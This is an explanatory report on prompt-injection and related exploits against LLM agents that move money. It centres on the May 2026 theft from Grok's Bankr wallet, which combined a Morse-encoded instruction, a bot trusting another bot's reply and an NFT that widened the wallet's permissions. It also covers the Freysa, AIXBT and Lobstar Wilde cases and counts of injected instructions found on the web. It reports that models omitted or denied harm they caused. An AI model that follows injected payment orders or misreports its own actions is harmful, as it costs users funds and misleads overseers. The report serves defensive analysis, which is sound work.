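# Encoding tricks, transitive trust and permission elevation: recurring exploits against LLM agents that handle money

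## How a language-model agent moves money, and where its guardrails sit

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model plan and act. The model only produces text, so the surrounding software reads part of that text as commands, carries them out and returns the results to the model, which then chooses the next step. Some agents can send payments, trade or sign blockchain transactions, and attackers have tricked such agents into paying them, as in the thefts from Bankr wallets in May 2026. Attackers repeatedly use three methods: they hide an instruction in an encoding, pass it through an agent or tool that another system trusts, or expand the agent's permissions before asking for the money.

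Developers are adding payment tools quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* counted 46 public tool servers able to execute payments in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later, concentrated in cryptocurrency. The paper behind that count, Stein (2026), also tracked downloads but could not observe whether agents then called the tools. The count therefore shows growth in the payment tools available to agents, not in how much money agents move.

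### Wallets, keys and tokens

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a bank in charge. An account on it is an address controlled by a private key, which is a long secret number. Anyone who has the key can produce the digital signature that the network requires before it moves anything. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes the key as a bearer asset because possession alone gives control, as with banknotes. Access keys for ordinary web services are weaker, since the service can limit what each one does.

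A wallet is software that keeps keys and signs with them. With a custodial wallet, a company holds the key and signs when the customer or the customer's agent tells it to.

A token is a unit of value or ownership tracked by a smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain. USDC is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one US dollar. Units of USDC are interchangeable, whereas each non-fungible token, or NFT, is unique. People trade NFTs as art, but a service can also use one as a membership card that unlocks extra features for any wallet holding it. On most blockchains, anyone can send a token or an NFT to any address without the owner's consent, which matters for permission elevation.

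### One payment, from request to settlement

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which a person asks a shopping agent to buy a coffee subscription and pay the merchant by Friday, using at most 25 dollars in USDC on the Base blockchain.

Text enters the model's context, which is everything the model works from at a given moment: the developer's standing instructions, the buyer's request, descriptions of the available tools, the merchant's web page, and later the results of earlier actions. The developer may filter incoming text for suspicious content, and that filter is often the only check at this point.

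**The model proposes a tool call.** A tool is a function the agent can use, and a tool call is a short structured message that names the function and supplies its inputs. For a payment, the inputs are an address, an amount and a currency. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as one open standard to replace a custom connection for every data source. The agent's software, called the client, requests a list of tools from a server. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs, and the model picks one of the tools. The only check on this choice is the model's training, which may lead it to refuse.

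**The application parses the call.** The client reads the model's message and passes it to the server that runs the tool. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July 2026 revision of the specification, servers must validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Validation should reject a malformed address, but it will accept a well-formed one that belongs to a thief, because the format of a request doesn't show who wanted it. A person might notice, and the specification says that a human "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, but this is a recommendation, while input validation is a "must".

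Tools can also carry labels, such as one that marks a tool as read-only, and clients use these to decide whether to ask for confirmation. Model Context Protocol (2026) warned on its blog that an untrusted server can label its tools falsely. It described labels as hints and argued that anyone who needs a guarantee should look for it in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime.

**An authorisation check approves or refuses the payment.** Code outside the model compares the proposed payment with rules that the buyer or operator set in advance, such as a spending cap, an expiry date or an allowlist of recipients. The wallet software, the custodian or a smart contract can run this check. Some agents have no such check. If the application holds the signing key itself, or a credential that the custodian always accepts, the payment is signed as soon as the application parses the model's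 tool call.

Signing a payment with a key proves that someone with access to the key approved its exact content. The signature doesn't record who first asked for the payment.

**The payment settles.** Someone submits the signed authorisation to the network. In x402, one of several new payment protocols for agents, a service called a facilitator does this for the merchant after checking that the payment meets the merchant's requirements. The network then confirms that the signature is valid, the funds exist and nobody has already used the authorisation, and updates the ledger.

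The check before signing is harder than it looks, because a wallet can sign more than simple transfers. In the coffee example, You and colleagues suppose that the wallet receives a "permit", a message that lets a named party draw on the buyer's tokens. The merchant's address, amount (25 USDC), network (Base) and deadline (Friday) all match the buyer's instructions. But the deadline limits only when someone may submit the permit. Once submitted, the permit creates an allowance with no end date, and the merchant, or a thief who steals the merchant's key a month later, can send the 25 USDC to any address.

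To see which checks miss such cases, You and colleagues generated 2,130 signed objects and ran programs against them, finding a transfer that broke the buyer's terms for 1,680. Of these, 265 passed both a comparison of the displayed fields and an address allowlist. Simulating the intended payment let through 840, because a simulation shows only one use of the object and an attacker may choose another. Facilitator checks applied to 780 of the faulty objects and accepted 120 when the requirements came from the buyer's instructions, but 690 when the merchant had written them. The collection contains deliberate faults, so these numbers indicate what each check misses but don't measure how often real payments go wrong.

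### The model, the application layer and the authorisation layer

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop an agent from doing what it should not. Some guardrails are refusals trained into the model. Others are in the application layer, which consists of prompts, filters, parsers and the bot's logic. The rest are in the authorisation layer, which is code outside the model that decides whether a proposed transaction may be signed or settled.

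Distinguishing these layers matters when money goes missing, because fixing one may not correct a fault in another. Better refusal training will not help if the bot executes any reply that looks like a payment order, and a stricter parser will not lower a spending cap that someone has already raised. Human approval causes confusion because it can sit in either the application or the wallet. A confirmation box in the application offers no protection once a developer switches it off, whereas a wallet that requires its owner to press a button before it signs does not depend on the application.

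How much human approval remains varies a good deal. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security in commerce, distinguish four levels of autonomy:

- Level 0: the agent gives advice and people take every action.
- Level 1: the agent carries out types of transaction that people approved in advance, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions.
- Level 2: the agent transacts broadly within a policy, and people review its activity from time to time.
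- Level 3: people set goals and constraints, and nobody reviews individual transactions.

Stein points out that an agent's level depends more on its configuration than on its tools. The same coding agent can ask before each step or run many steps from a single prompt, depending on a setting. At levels 2 and 3, no person looks at a payment before it goes out, so if the model has accepted a false instruction and the application has parsed it, only the rules in the authorisation layer can still stop the signature. Mao and colleagues note that a tight spending policy blocks legitimate business and a loose one lets large thefts through, so operators have to choose a policy somewhere in between.

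### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text supplied by an attacker that a model treats as an instruction. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes two forms in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's user and enters the instruction. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the instruction in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool call, and the user is often the victim. Mao and colleagues, however, call an instruction hidden in a news feed "direct", though it is indirect by NIST's definition because the user did not write it. The distinction is also less clear for agents that take requests in public, because a stranger who posts a message to one is momentarily its user but has no right to the money in its wallet.

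Jailbreaking means getting round the restrictions on what a model will produce, for example to obtain instructions for a weapon. People often confuse it with prompt injection, a term coined by the software developer Simon Willison. Willison (2024) separates the two by specifying that prompt injection requires an application that joins its developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text. NIST distinguishes them less sharply and treats a jailbreak as one of the things an attacker might inject.

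A model trained to refuse dangerous requests has no obvious reason to refuse to send 25 dollars to an address, because the payment is harmless if the right person asked for it. Refusal training can therefore work as intended and still leave theft possible.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because of how they process text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack by marking in advance which parts of a query are data. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it predicts the next token (here meaning a fragment of text, unrelated to the tokens on a blockchain) from all the text before it, whoever wrote it. Developers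 can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to give less weight to instructions inside data, but David C doubts that anyone will eliminate the vulnerability completely. He advises developers to put more of their effort into deterministic code that limits what the system can do, and not to use a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), writing about blockchains in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, similarly expect model-level defences to prove inadequate as agents gain access to infrastructure. Both arguments are based on how the systems work. Deterministic code can also check the wrong thing, as the permit in the coffee purchase shows.

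### The three exploit classes

An **encoding trick** is an instruction written in a form that a filter does not recognise but the model can decode. NIST lists encodings, ciphers and translation among known attack techniques, and explains that a model may understand such text even though its safety training did not cover it. NIST discusses these techniques as jailbreaks, but an attacker can also exploit the same gap just to get a payment order to the model.

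**Transitive trust** means accepting a request because a trusted agent or tool passed it on, without checking who first made it. Security engineers call the general pattern a "confused deputy", in which a component with high privileges acts for someone with low ones. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only the privileges of the party whose text it is handling.

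**Permission elevation** is any step that widens what an agent may do, such as a new entitlement, a higher spending limit or a reused approval. No money moves at this step, so it may not look like an attack. The theft happens later, through a payment that the rules now allow.

| Step | Layer | Where the exploits act |
|---|---|---|
| Text enters the context | Application | Encoding trick: the filter misses the instruction. Transitive trust: the text arrives from a trusted source. |
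| Model proposes a tool call | Model | Encoding trick: the model decodes the instruction and follows it. |
| Application parses the call | Application | Transitive trust: a bot takes another agent's output as an order. |
| Authorisation check | Authorisation | Permission elevation: the limit or entitlement is already wider. |
| Key signs | Authorisation | Permission elevation: the signature itself grants a lasting allowance. |
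| Payment settles | Network, plus any limits in a smart contract | None needed: to the network the transfer is valid. |

An attacker may need only one of the three exploits. If an agent has a high spending limit and no filter, the attacker can send it a message that it accepts as an order, without encoding the message or elevating the agent's permissions.

### Why money changes the stakes

Algithami contrasts a blockchain transaction with a request to an ordinary web service such as a weather feed. A wrong answer from the feed does little harm, and the program can repeat the request. A transfer changes the ledger, and nobody can cancel it once the network has finalised it. Finality takes seconds on some blockchains and, by convention, about an hour on Bitcoin.

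An attacker who steals crypto tokens also has the money immediately, whereas one who steals passwords or documents still has to find a buyer. According to Allen and colleagues, a characteristic feature of cryptocurrency is that people can create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification. The receiving address may therefore not be traceable to anyone. Stein estimates that criminals have extracted hundreds of thousands of dollars in cryptocurrency by manipulating agents. If messages to an agent are free, an attacker can also keep trying until one works.

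Issuers of some stablecoins can freeze stolen tokens at a given address, and an exchange can block the account into which a thief deposits them. These remedies are partial because someone must act before the thief moves the tokens again, and neither reverses the original transfer.

Card and bank payments are easier to reverse than blockchain transfers. A cardholder who does not recognise a charge can dispute it with the bank that issued the card, often weeks later, and that bank can recover the money through the merchant's bank. A bank that learns of a fraudulent transfer can ask the receiving bank to return it, though this often fails if the recipient has already emptied the account, and instant payments shorten the time available. In both cases the institutions know who their customers are and have a procedure for contesting the payment. An agent with a company card can still lose money,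 but its owner can dispute the charge. With a blockchain wallet, checks need to stop a bad transfer before it is final.

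## Case study: the thefts from Bankr wallets in May 2026

Bankr is a service that trades, sends and launches crypto tokens in response to plain-language requests. Its account on the social network X, Bankrbot, reads posts that tag it and carries out those it recognises as orders. On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot sent 3 billion tokens to a stranger from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. Reports describe an encoded message, a bot that trusted another bot and a membership that gave the wallet more permissions, so the attack combined all three exploit classes. On 19 May, Bankr halted transactions because an attacker had gained access to 14 users' wallets. Some commentators blamed the same weakness, but there is little evidence that the two incidents had a common cause.

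### How Grok came to have a wallet

Bankr creates a wallet on the Base blockchain for every X account that interacts with its bot. It uses Privy, a tool that connects X logins to cryptocurrency wallets, according to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025). A person can manage the wallet by logging in to Bankr's website with their X credentials. Grok's X account, however, is operated by a program that answers the public, and nobody at xAI administered its wallet.

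Grok began using Bankr by accident in March 2025. According to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*, an X user asked Grok on 7 March to suggest a name for a new token that Bankr could launch. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankrbot treated the reply as a request to issue the token. At the time, an account had to hold 5 million of Bankr's own tokens to launch a new one, and Grok's wallet held too few. Someone from the Bankr community sent it the missing tokens, and the launch went ahead. Other users then coaxed Grok into suggesting 16 more tokens.

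Nobody stole anything in this episode. Grok's wallet received a share of the trading fees on the new tokens, and The Block put the total at over half a million dollars by 13 March. *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), from the OECD's monitor of AI news, found no evidence of harm. Still, without needing an encoded message, one stranger had drawn text out of Grok that Bankrbot acted on, and another had removed a restriction on Grok's wallet by sending it an asset.

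Bankr's founder, who goes by Deployer or 0xDeployer, then stopped the bot from responding to Grok but left the money in Grok's wallet. He told The Block that Grok was "not built to responsibly manage its own wallet", so he had recognised the danger to the wallet some fourteen months before the theft.

### The theft of 4 May

The transfer is beyond dispute. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* gives its identifier on Base and its block number, 45,543,997, so anyone can look it up. Bankrbot also reported the payment on X, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. The evidence for the earlier steps is weaker, consisting of Bankr's statements, onlookers' posts and journalists' reconstructions of a message that no longer exists.

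The attack seems to have started with the wallet's permissions. Bankr's club membership is an NFT. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker gave Grok's wallet a membership NFT, which activated its full transfer capabilities. Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, a post for the AI-testing company Giskard, adds that the NFT let Grok bypass the standard transfer limits. CryptoSlate instead reports that the attacker "identified" an NFT in the wallet before the incident.

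More sources say that the attacker sent the NFT than that the attacker found it already in the wallet, but these sources may not be independent of each other. John attributes the explanation to a single X user, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, a summary of press reports, says only that the attacker "reportedly" sent the NFT. An NFT transfer leaves a public record on the blockchain, as a DRB transfer does, so the record could settle the question, but none of these accounts identifies the transaction.

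Next, the attacker wrote to Grok on X, reportedly asking it to translate a payment instruction written in Morse code. The post later disappeared, and the attacker's X account was gone within minutes of the transfer. CryptoSlate could not examine the original post and says its formatting may have involved other tricks. John writes that nobody recovered the exact text, and lists Morse code as one of several techniques known from similar attacks.

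The most specific account of the wording comes from Grok, which answered users' questions about it afterwards. MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K using Morse code* (2026), a repost of an article by the news site Cryptopolitan, relies on Grok's account, but a chatbot's account of its own conduct is poor evidence. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents offline and ran current models through them. In 77 of the 136 sessions where Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied it.

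Grok then replied in public. According to CryptoSlate, the reply tagged Bankrbot and contained the instruction in plain English. BeInCrypto and John instead describe Grok as the agent that authorised the payment, which suggests that Grok had a payment tool and misused it. CryptoSlate's version fits better with how Bankr works on X. Grok wrote a post, as it routinely does, and Bankrbot turned it into a transaction.

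Bankrbot accepted the post as an order from the owner of Grok's wallet. Bankr said after the theft that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet", and the post did come from Grok's account, so Bankrbot was correct under the company's own rule. But Grok replies to strangers, so a stranger can influence what the account posts without controlling it. Rivera Campos concludes that anyone who could influence Grok's activity on X effectively controlled the wallet.

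Bankr also said that it does not hold the wallet's keys or have custody of the funds, while BeInCrypto reports that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. Both can be true if an outside service keeps the key and signs at the request of Bankr's software, as the link with Privy suggests. In that case, the attacker did not need to steal a key, because a post that Bankrbot recognised as an order was enough to obtain a signature.

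### How much each exploit contributed

The evidence is strongest for transitive trust. Bankr says a prompt injection got Grok to issue a transfer instruction, and Deployer traced the failure to the missing block on Grok's replies. If Bankrbot had ignored Grok, as it did for a time after March 2025, the translated message would not have triggered a transfer.

The attacker may not have needed Morse code. Rivera Campos writes that the encoded message looked harmless to Grok's safety layer, which is plausible, but offers no evidence of how Grok would have handled the same request in English. In March 2025 users easily got Grok to address Bankrbot in ordinary language. Grok may treat a request to send money more cautiously than a request to name a token, in which case the encoding mattered. Or the encoding may have only hidden the order from people reading the attacker's post. Nobody can now test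 this with the original post, which has been deleted, but later experiments can send a model the same request both encoded and in plain English.

The NFT's role is the most doubtful part of the case. If Grok's wallet could not make large transfers without a membership, as most reports say, the theft depended on permission elevation. But Bankr, as quoted by BeInCrypto, blames the prompt injection and does not mention the NFT. CryptoSlate treats the membership as part of the wallet's permissions, not the whole explanation. If the NFT was already in the wallet, someone else had expanded the wallet's permissions earlier, and the attacker only took advantage of them.

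The rule that gave the NFT its effect matters more to a defender than the sender's identity. People can send NFTs to a wallet unasked, so a service that grants new powers to any wallet holding a particular NFT lets outsiders change what that wallet may do. Bankr had already seen a harmless version of this in 2025, when a community member topped up Grok's wallet. CryptoSlate recommends a separate review before a wallet gains new capabilities, which would address the problem regardless of who sent the NFT.

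### What the thief took and what came back

Every source gives the amount stolen as 3 billion DRB, but estimates of its value range from about $150,000 to $200,000. They differ because they use different token prices, which work out at between $0.00005 and $0.000067. BeInCrypto and John both give about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives the whole range, but it is labelled as AI-generated from news reports, so it adds no independent estimate.

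The attacker probably earned less than the tokens' quoted value before the sale, and none of these figures measures the actual proceeds. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them almost at once. MEXC describes DRB as a very thinly traded token whose price crashed after the theft and then recovered. A large sale in a thin market pushes the price down while the sale is still under way.

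Deployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some of the funds as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. A group called the DRB Task Force rejected that description and called the case outright theft. It said the attacker offered to return 80% only after community members had obtained his personal details.

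MEXC's article, by contrast, reports that Grok's wallet received all the funds back, converted into USDC and ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. This may mean only that everything the attacker returned was in those two currencies. He had already sold the DRB, so any percentage also depends on whether it is calculated from the tokens' value before the sale or from the money the sale raised. Bankr's 80% is the best available figure, but it comes from the company whose software made the payment.

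The recovery, whatever its size, depended on the attacker being identifiable. If he had hidden his identity better, the DRB community would have had nothing to bargain with.

### The lost block and the controls that followed

Deployer explained after the theft that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a block written into its code that made it ignore replies from Grok. The block was meant to stop one language model from passing a prompt injection to another. It was probably the block of March 2025 or a descendant of it, although Deployer gave a different reason for it then. Bankr's developers did not carry the block over when they rewrote the agent. The rewrite's date is not in the reports, so it is unclear how long Grok's wallet was exposed.

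A block like this is easy to lose because it applies to only one account. The new agent would have worked normally for every other customer without it, and only a test that sent an order from Grok's account and checked that it was refused would have revealed the gap. The block also covered only Grok, although any other chatbot that answers strangers on X and has a Bankr wallet would pose the same risk.

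Bankr responded by putting a stronger block on Grok's account. Deployer also pointed wallet owners to a switch that stops Bankr from acting on X replies, and to restrictions on API keys, the credentials that other programs use to access the service. BeInCrypto reports these as new features, but according to CryptoSlate, Deployer was describing existing controls. If CryptoSlate is right, Bankr had some of the necessary tools before the theft, but nobody had applied them to Grok's wallet.

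In August 2026, Bankr's support page *Protecting Your Account* listed a fuller set of controls. Some apply to the whole wallet and others to a single API key, and a transaction has to satisfy both kinds. The table compares these controls with the order that Bankrbot carried out on 4 May.

| Control | Setting | Likely effect on the order of 4 May |
|---|---|---|
| Block on Grok's replies | Bankr reinstated it after the theft | Stops the order, but covers only Grok |
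| Switch against orders from X replies | Optional for each account | Stops the order if the owner has used the switch |
| Limit of $500 per transaction and $500 per 24 hours | On by default | Rejects the transfer |
| Allowlist of recipients for the wallet | Off by default | Rejects the transfer, since the address was new |
| Pause on all outgoing transactions | Off by default | Helps only if someone pauses the wallet beforehand |
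| Network-address allowlist, recipient allowlist and read-only mode for an API key | Optional for each key | None, since the order came through X |

The spending limit matters most here because it is on by default. Nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet, so nobody there was likely to switch on an optional control on Bankr's website. At $500 a day, a thief would have needed almost a year to take $174,000. The limit evidently did not restrain Grok's wallet on 4 May. Bankr may have introduced it later, or the membership NFT may have lifted it, as Rivera Campos's account implies. The support page does not cover how membership affects the limits, so it is unclear whether a gifted NFT can still remove them.

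Outside recommendations cover every stage of the attack. CryptoSlate suggests that a chatbot's operator decode and classify messages before publishing a reply, and remove text that looks like a command to another bot. It places more emphasis on code outside the model that checks the recipient, token, amount and timing of a payment. Rivera Campos recommends transaction limits and human confirmation for large irreversible payments, and advises developers to distrust any text that has passed through a translation step. Giskard sells tests for such weaknesses, but these measures do not require its product.

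A defender who checks the payment instead of the message does not need to anticipate the attacker's next encoding. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) uses the Grok theft to illustrate this. Its scheme compares the recorded recipient and amount with a mandate registered in advance, so the verdict does not depend on how the attacker persuaded the agent. Changing the cap or the allowlist requires registering a new promise, so an unsolicited NFT would not alter the terms.

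### The breach of 14 wallets

Bankr's second incident in May affected ordinary users. On 19 May the company disabled transactions after reports of compromised wallets, then confirmed that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets and promised to reimburse the owners. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* (2026) put the loss at roughly $150,000. It also cited the blockchain security company SlowMist, which had found around $440,000 in three addresses linked to the attacker.

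The lower amount is an estimate of what left the 14 wallets, while the higher one, $440,000, is what the attacker's addresses held. The higher amount could include money from other thefts, money the attacker already had, or money from victims Bankr had not yet found. The reports do not trace the deposits, so $440,000 should not be taken as the amount stolen from Bankr's users.

SlowMist's founder, Yu Xian, called the breach a social engineering attack on the trust between automated agents, and pointed to interactions between Grok and Bankrbot that allowed unauthorised signing. Yellow therefore presented it as another case of prompt injection. But on 4 May, Grok's reply moved money from Grok's own wallet, because Bankr links each wallet to one X account. To empty 14 other people's wallets in the same way, an attacker would also have had to make Bankrbot treat a post as an order from each of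 those people. Neither Yu Xian's remarks, as Yellow reports them, nor the rest of the coverage describes how that could have happened. Bankr had also restored its block on Grok by the time those 14 wallets were emptied.

Bankr's advice to the victims suggests other possibilities. The company told them to abandon the affected wallets because the attacker might have their seed phrases, the lists of words from which a wallet derives its keys. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) adds that Bankr told them to create new wallets on clean devices, cancel open spending permissions and look for malware and rogue browser extensions. This is advice for people whose keys or devices may be compromised, and the attacker on 4 May had needed neither. However, Bankr may have given it as a precaution before it knew the cause.

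The wallets lost an average of more than $10,000 each, which would have taken about three weeks to withdraw under a limit of $500 a day. Either the limit was not yet in force for these wallets or the attacker bypassed Bankr's transaction checks, which someone holding the keys could do.

QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), a newsletter from a company that audits blockchain software, lists Bankr among the month's victims of compromised keys, with a loss of $170,000. It gives no evidence that keys were compromised and does not identify the Bankr incident. The amount is closer to most estimates of the theft from Grok's wallet, but everything else on record about that theft contradicts the claim that a key was stolen. The entry is therefore weak evidence that someone stole the 14 users' keys.

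A transfer looks the same on the ledger whether a bot misread a post, an attacker copied a key, or an attacker stole a session token, the credential that keeps a user logged in to a website. Bankr's internal logs might show which of these happened, but the public accounts include no technical post-mortem based on them. Until one is published, the cause of the theft is best treated as unknown, and the breach should not be counted as a second success for the method used against Grok's wallet.

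### Repeating the relay with other models

Wang and colleagues simulated the theft of 4 May along with other incidents. They paired each simulation with a control that removed only the suspected cause, and used code to check the final state for harm. In the Grok case, harm meant that an agent with special privileges acted for an outsider. They ran five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times each. None of these models repeated the mistake, but Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, an older and smaller model, did.

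Wang and colleagues conclude that the report describes a mistake current models no longer make. That may be too strong for this case, because they did not test Grok and could not reproduce a deleted message or the private code of Bankr's agent. Also, finding no harm in about 15 sessions is consistent with a success rate of up to 20%, which would be enough for an attacker who can post on X for free.

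Resistance to this relay also did not protect against other failures between agents. Seven of the nine multi-agent incidents in the study caused significantly more harm when the suspected cause was present. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna sent account balances out of a shared workspace in 20 of 30 repeated sessions and in none of the 60 control sessions.

The catalogue behind the study suggests that the Grok theft is unusual among documented losses. Of 72 incidents that caused harm outside a test, Wang and colleagues found that 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. They counted public reports, which miss thefts that victims didn't notice or chose not to publicise, so the true share of prompt injection could be higher. The Grok theft shows that a stranger's public post can move a six-figure sum out of an agent's wallet. But the Morse code, the membership and the missing block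 were all present in this single case, so measuring how much each contributed would require tests that change one at a time.

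## Other incidents and measurements in the field

Three other agents made news by giving money away between November 2024 and February 2026. One was part of a contest that rewarded anyone who could persuade it to release its funds, one obeyed an intruder who had apparently gained access to its control panel, and one sent money by mistake. Researchers have found thousands of hidden instructions to AI systems on the web, including a few to make payments, but they have not confirmed a theft from an agent.

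### The Freysa contest

Freysa was an agent that guarded a prize fund. Its creators opened it to the public on 22 November 2024 and charged for each message in cryptocurrency. Anyone who got the agent to call its payout function would receive the whole fund and end the game. Willison reports in *0xfreysa/agent* that 195 people sent 482 messages and that the price of a message reached $444.36 by the end. He valued the prize at around $45,000, while The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) put it at about $47,000.

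The winner got the model to treat its payout function as a way to receive contributions, and then offered to contribute. This was a direct prompt injection, but it fits none of the three exploit classes because the message was in readable English, it came straight from the player, and the agent had been able to pay out from the start. Code outside the model could have caught the error by checking whether the transfer sent money out of the fund, regardless of how the model interpreted the function.

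Freysa is the best documented of the three cases. Its creators had published the prompt and source code, and Willison extracted what he thought was the winning conversation from the website. The rules offered the money to whoever could get it, so taking it was not theft.

The game stopped at the first success and nobody could try the winning message again, so one success in 482 messages does not give a success rate. *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis) reports that about 2% of the distinct submissions in two other injection contests achieved their goal. The price of a message also matters. Even at the final price, the prize was worth about a hundred messages, and a stranger who writes to an agent on social media usually pays nothing.

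### The AIXBT loss

On 18 March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, sent an attacker about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) suggests that the attacker used a series of social media posts to coax the agent into the transfer, which would make this a prompt injection. But the article also quotes the agent's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, who blamed unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard and said the losses were "not a result of agent manipulation".

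The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* follows the maintainer's version. According to the entry, the attacker reportedly entered the dashboard at 2:00 UTC and queued two prompts telling the agent to transfer the money. The Block mentions two "malicious replies", which are probably the same prompts, and this may be where the idea that the agent was manipulated came from.

If the maintainer is right, the attacker compromised the control panel and did not need to trick the model. The agent received an order through a channel its operators used and carried it out as it would have carried out theirs. The team's repairs fit this explanation. It paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved to new keys, none of which would stop an attack made through public posts. However, the maintainer had a reason to prefer this account, because a flaw in the agent could have damaged confidence in the product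 more, and the AIXBT token had already fallen by more than 21% that day. No detailed technical explanation was available when The Block reported the loss, and the database calls the events "alleged". A compromised panel is the more likely cause, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

The agent accepted the prompts because they came through the dashboard, so the case is closest to transitive trust. But the underlying failure was an ordinary break-in, and training a model to resist injected text does little against someone who has taken over its operator's account. A spending cap or an allowlist could have limited the loss, provided the intruder could not change it from the same dashboard.

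### Lobstar Wilde's mistake

On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. According to ForkLog, strangers then created LOBSTAR, a token named after the agent, and gave the agent 5% of the supply. Soon afterwards, a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him all of its LOBSTAR tokens.

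SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* values the tokens at roughly $441,000, while ForkLog values them at about $250,000. According to SolanaFloor, the recipient sold them for only about $40,000.

According to SolanaFloor, Pash said that a session had crashed and the agent had lost its information about the wallet. A model keeps information between sessions only if the surrounding software saves and reloads it, so an agent that restarts without a record of its holdings can easily mistake a large balance for a small one. The agent later posted that it had meant to send $4, but that post is no better evidence than Grok's account of the May 2026 theft.

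The stranger's plea may have been a lie, and it may have persuaded the agent to give him something, but it doesn't explain the size of the loss. He asked for 4 SOL and received a different asset worth hundreds of times as much. The case is best treated as an accident, like most of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues catalogued. A limit on the value of each transaction would still have stopped it, if the software enforcing the limit could price a token that was only days old.

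| Case | Sum | What failed | Exploit class | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, November 2024 | $45,000 to $47,000 | Model misread its payout function | None; direct prompt injection in a contest | Strong: public code and a conversation log |
| AIXBT, March 2025 | About $100,000 | Access to the dashboard, according to the maintainer | Closest to transitive trust; mainly a break-in | Moderate to weak: no technical report |
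| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | $250,000 to $441,000 as quoted; about $40,000 when sold | Agent lost its wallet information, according to the operator | None; accident | Moderate: the cause depends on the operator's account |

None of these three cases involved an encoding trick or permission elevation.

### Hidden instructions on web pages

Public incidents are too few to show how often attackers try to manipulate agents. Searching the web for injected instructions gives a better idea of the number of attempts, though it can't show how many succeed.

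Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses and produced 27,860 matches, many of them harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. After reviewing the matches, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. These pages came from only 285 hosts, since one website can repeat the same text on thousands of pages.

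The websites' own operators had placed 81% of the injections, and most of the injections were not attempts at theft. Khodayari and colleagues added injections from two other search services and sorted all 15,387 by purpose. An injection could have more than one purpose. They classed 8,894 as attempts to disrupt AI systems, for instance by making a model return random numbers. They also counted 4,093 that were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material from automated reuse, and 3,096 that were meant to make bots reveal themselves. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. No category covered stealing payments.

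When 13 models summarised pages containing 100 of the injections, they followed the injected instruction in under 2% of 5,200 trials. The models had no payment tools, so the result doesn't indicate how often an agent would pay.

*AI threats in the wild*, which Google published on 23 April 2026, reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's researchers searched several editions of Common Crawl for known phrases, used Gemini to classify the matches and checked the results by hand. The malicious category consisted of attempts to steal data or destroy files, so the rise doesn't measure attempts to obtain payments.

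Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also did not say whether it adjusted for the size of each edition, which varies between 2 and 3 billion pages. It described the attacks as unsophisticated, and mostly found individual website authors who seemed to be running experiments or pranks. It still expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication, because agents can now do more and attackers can automate their work.

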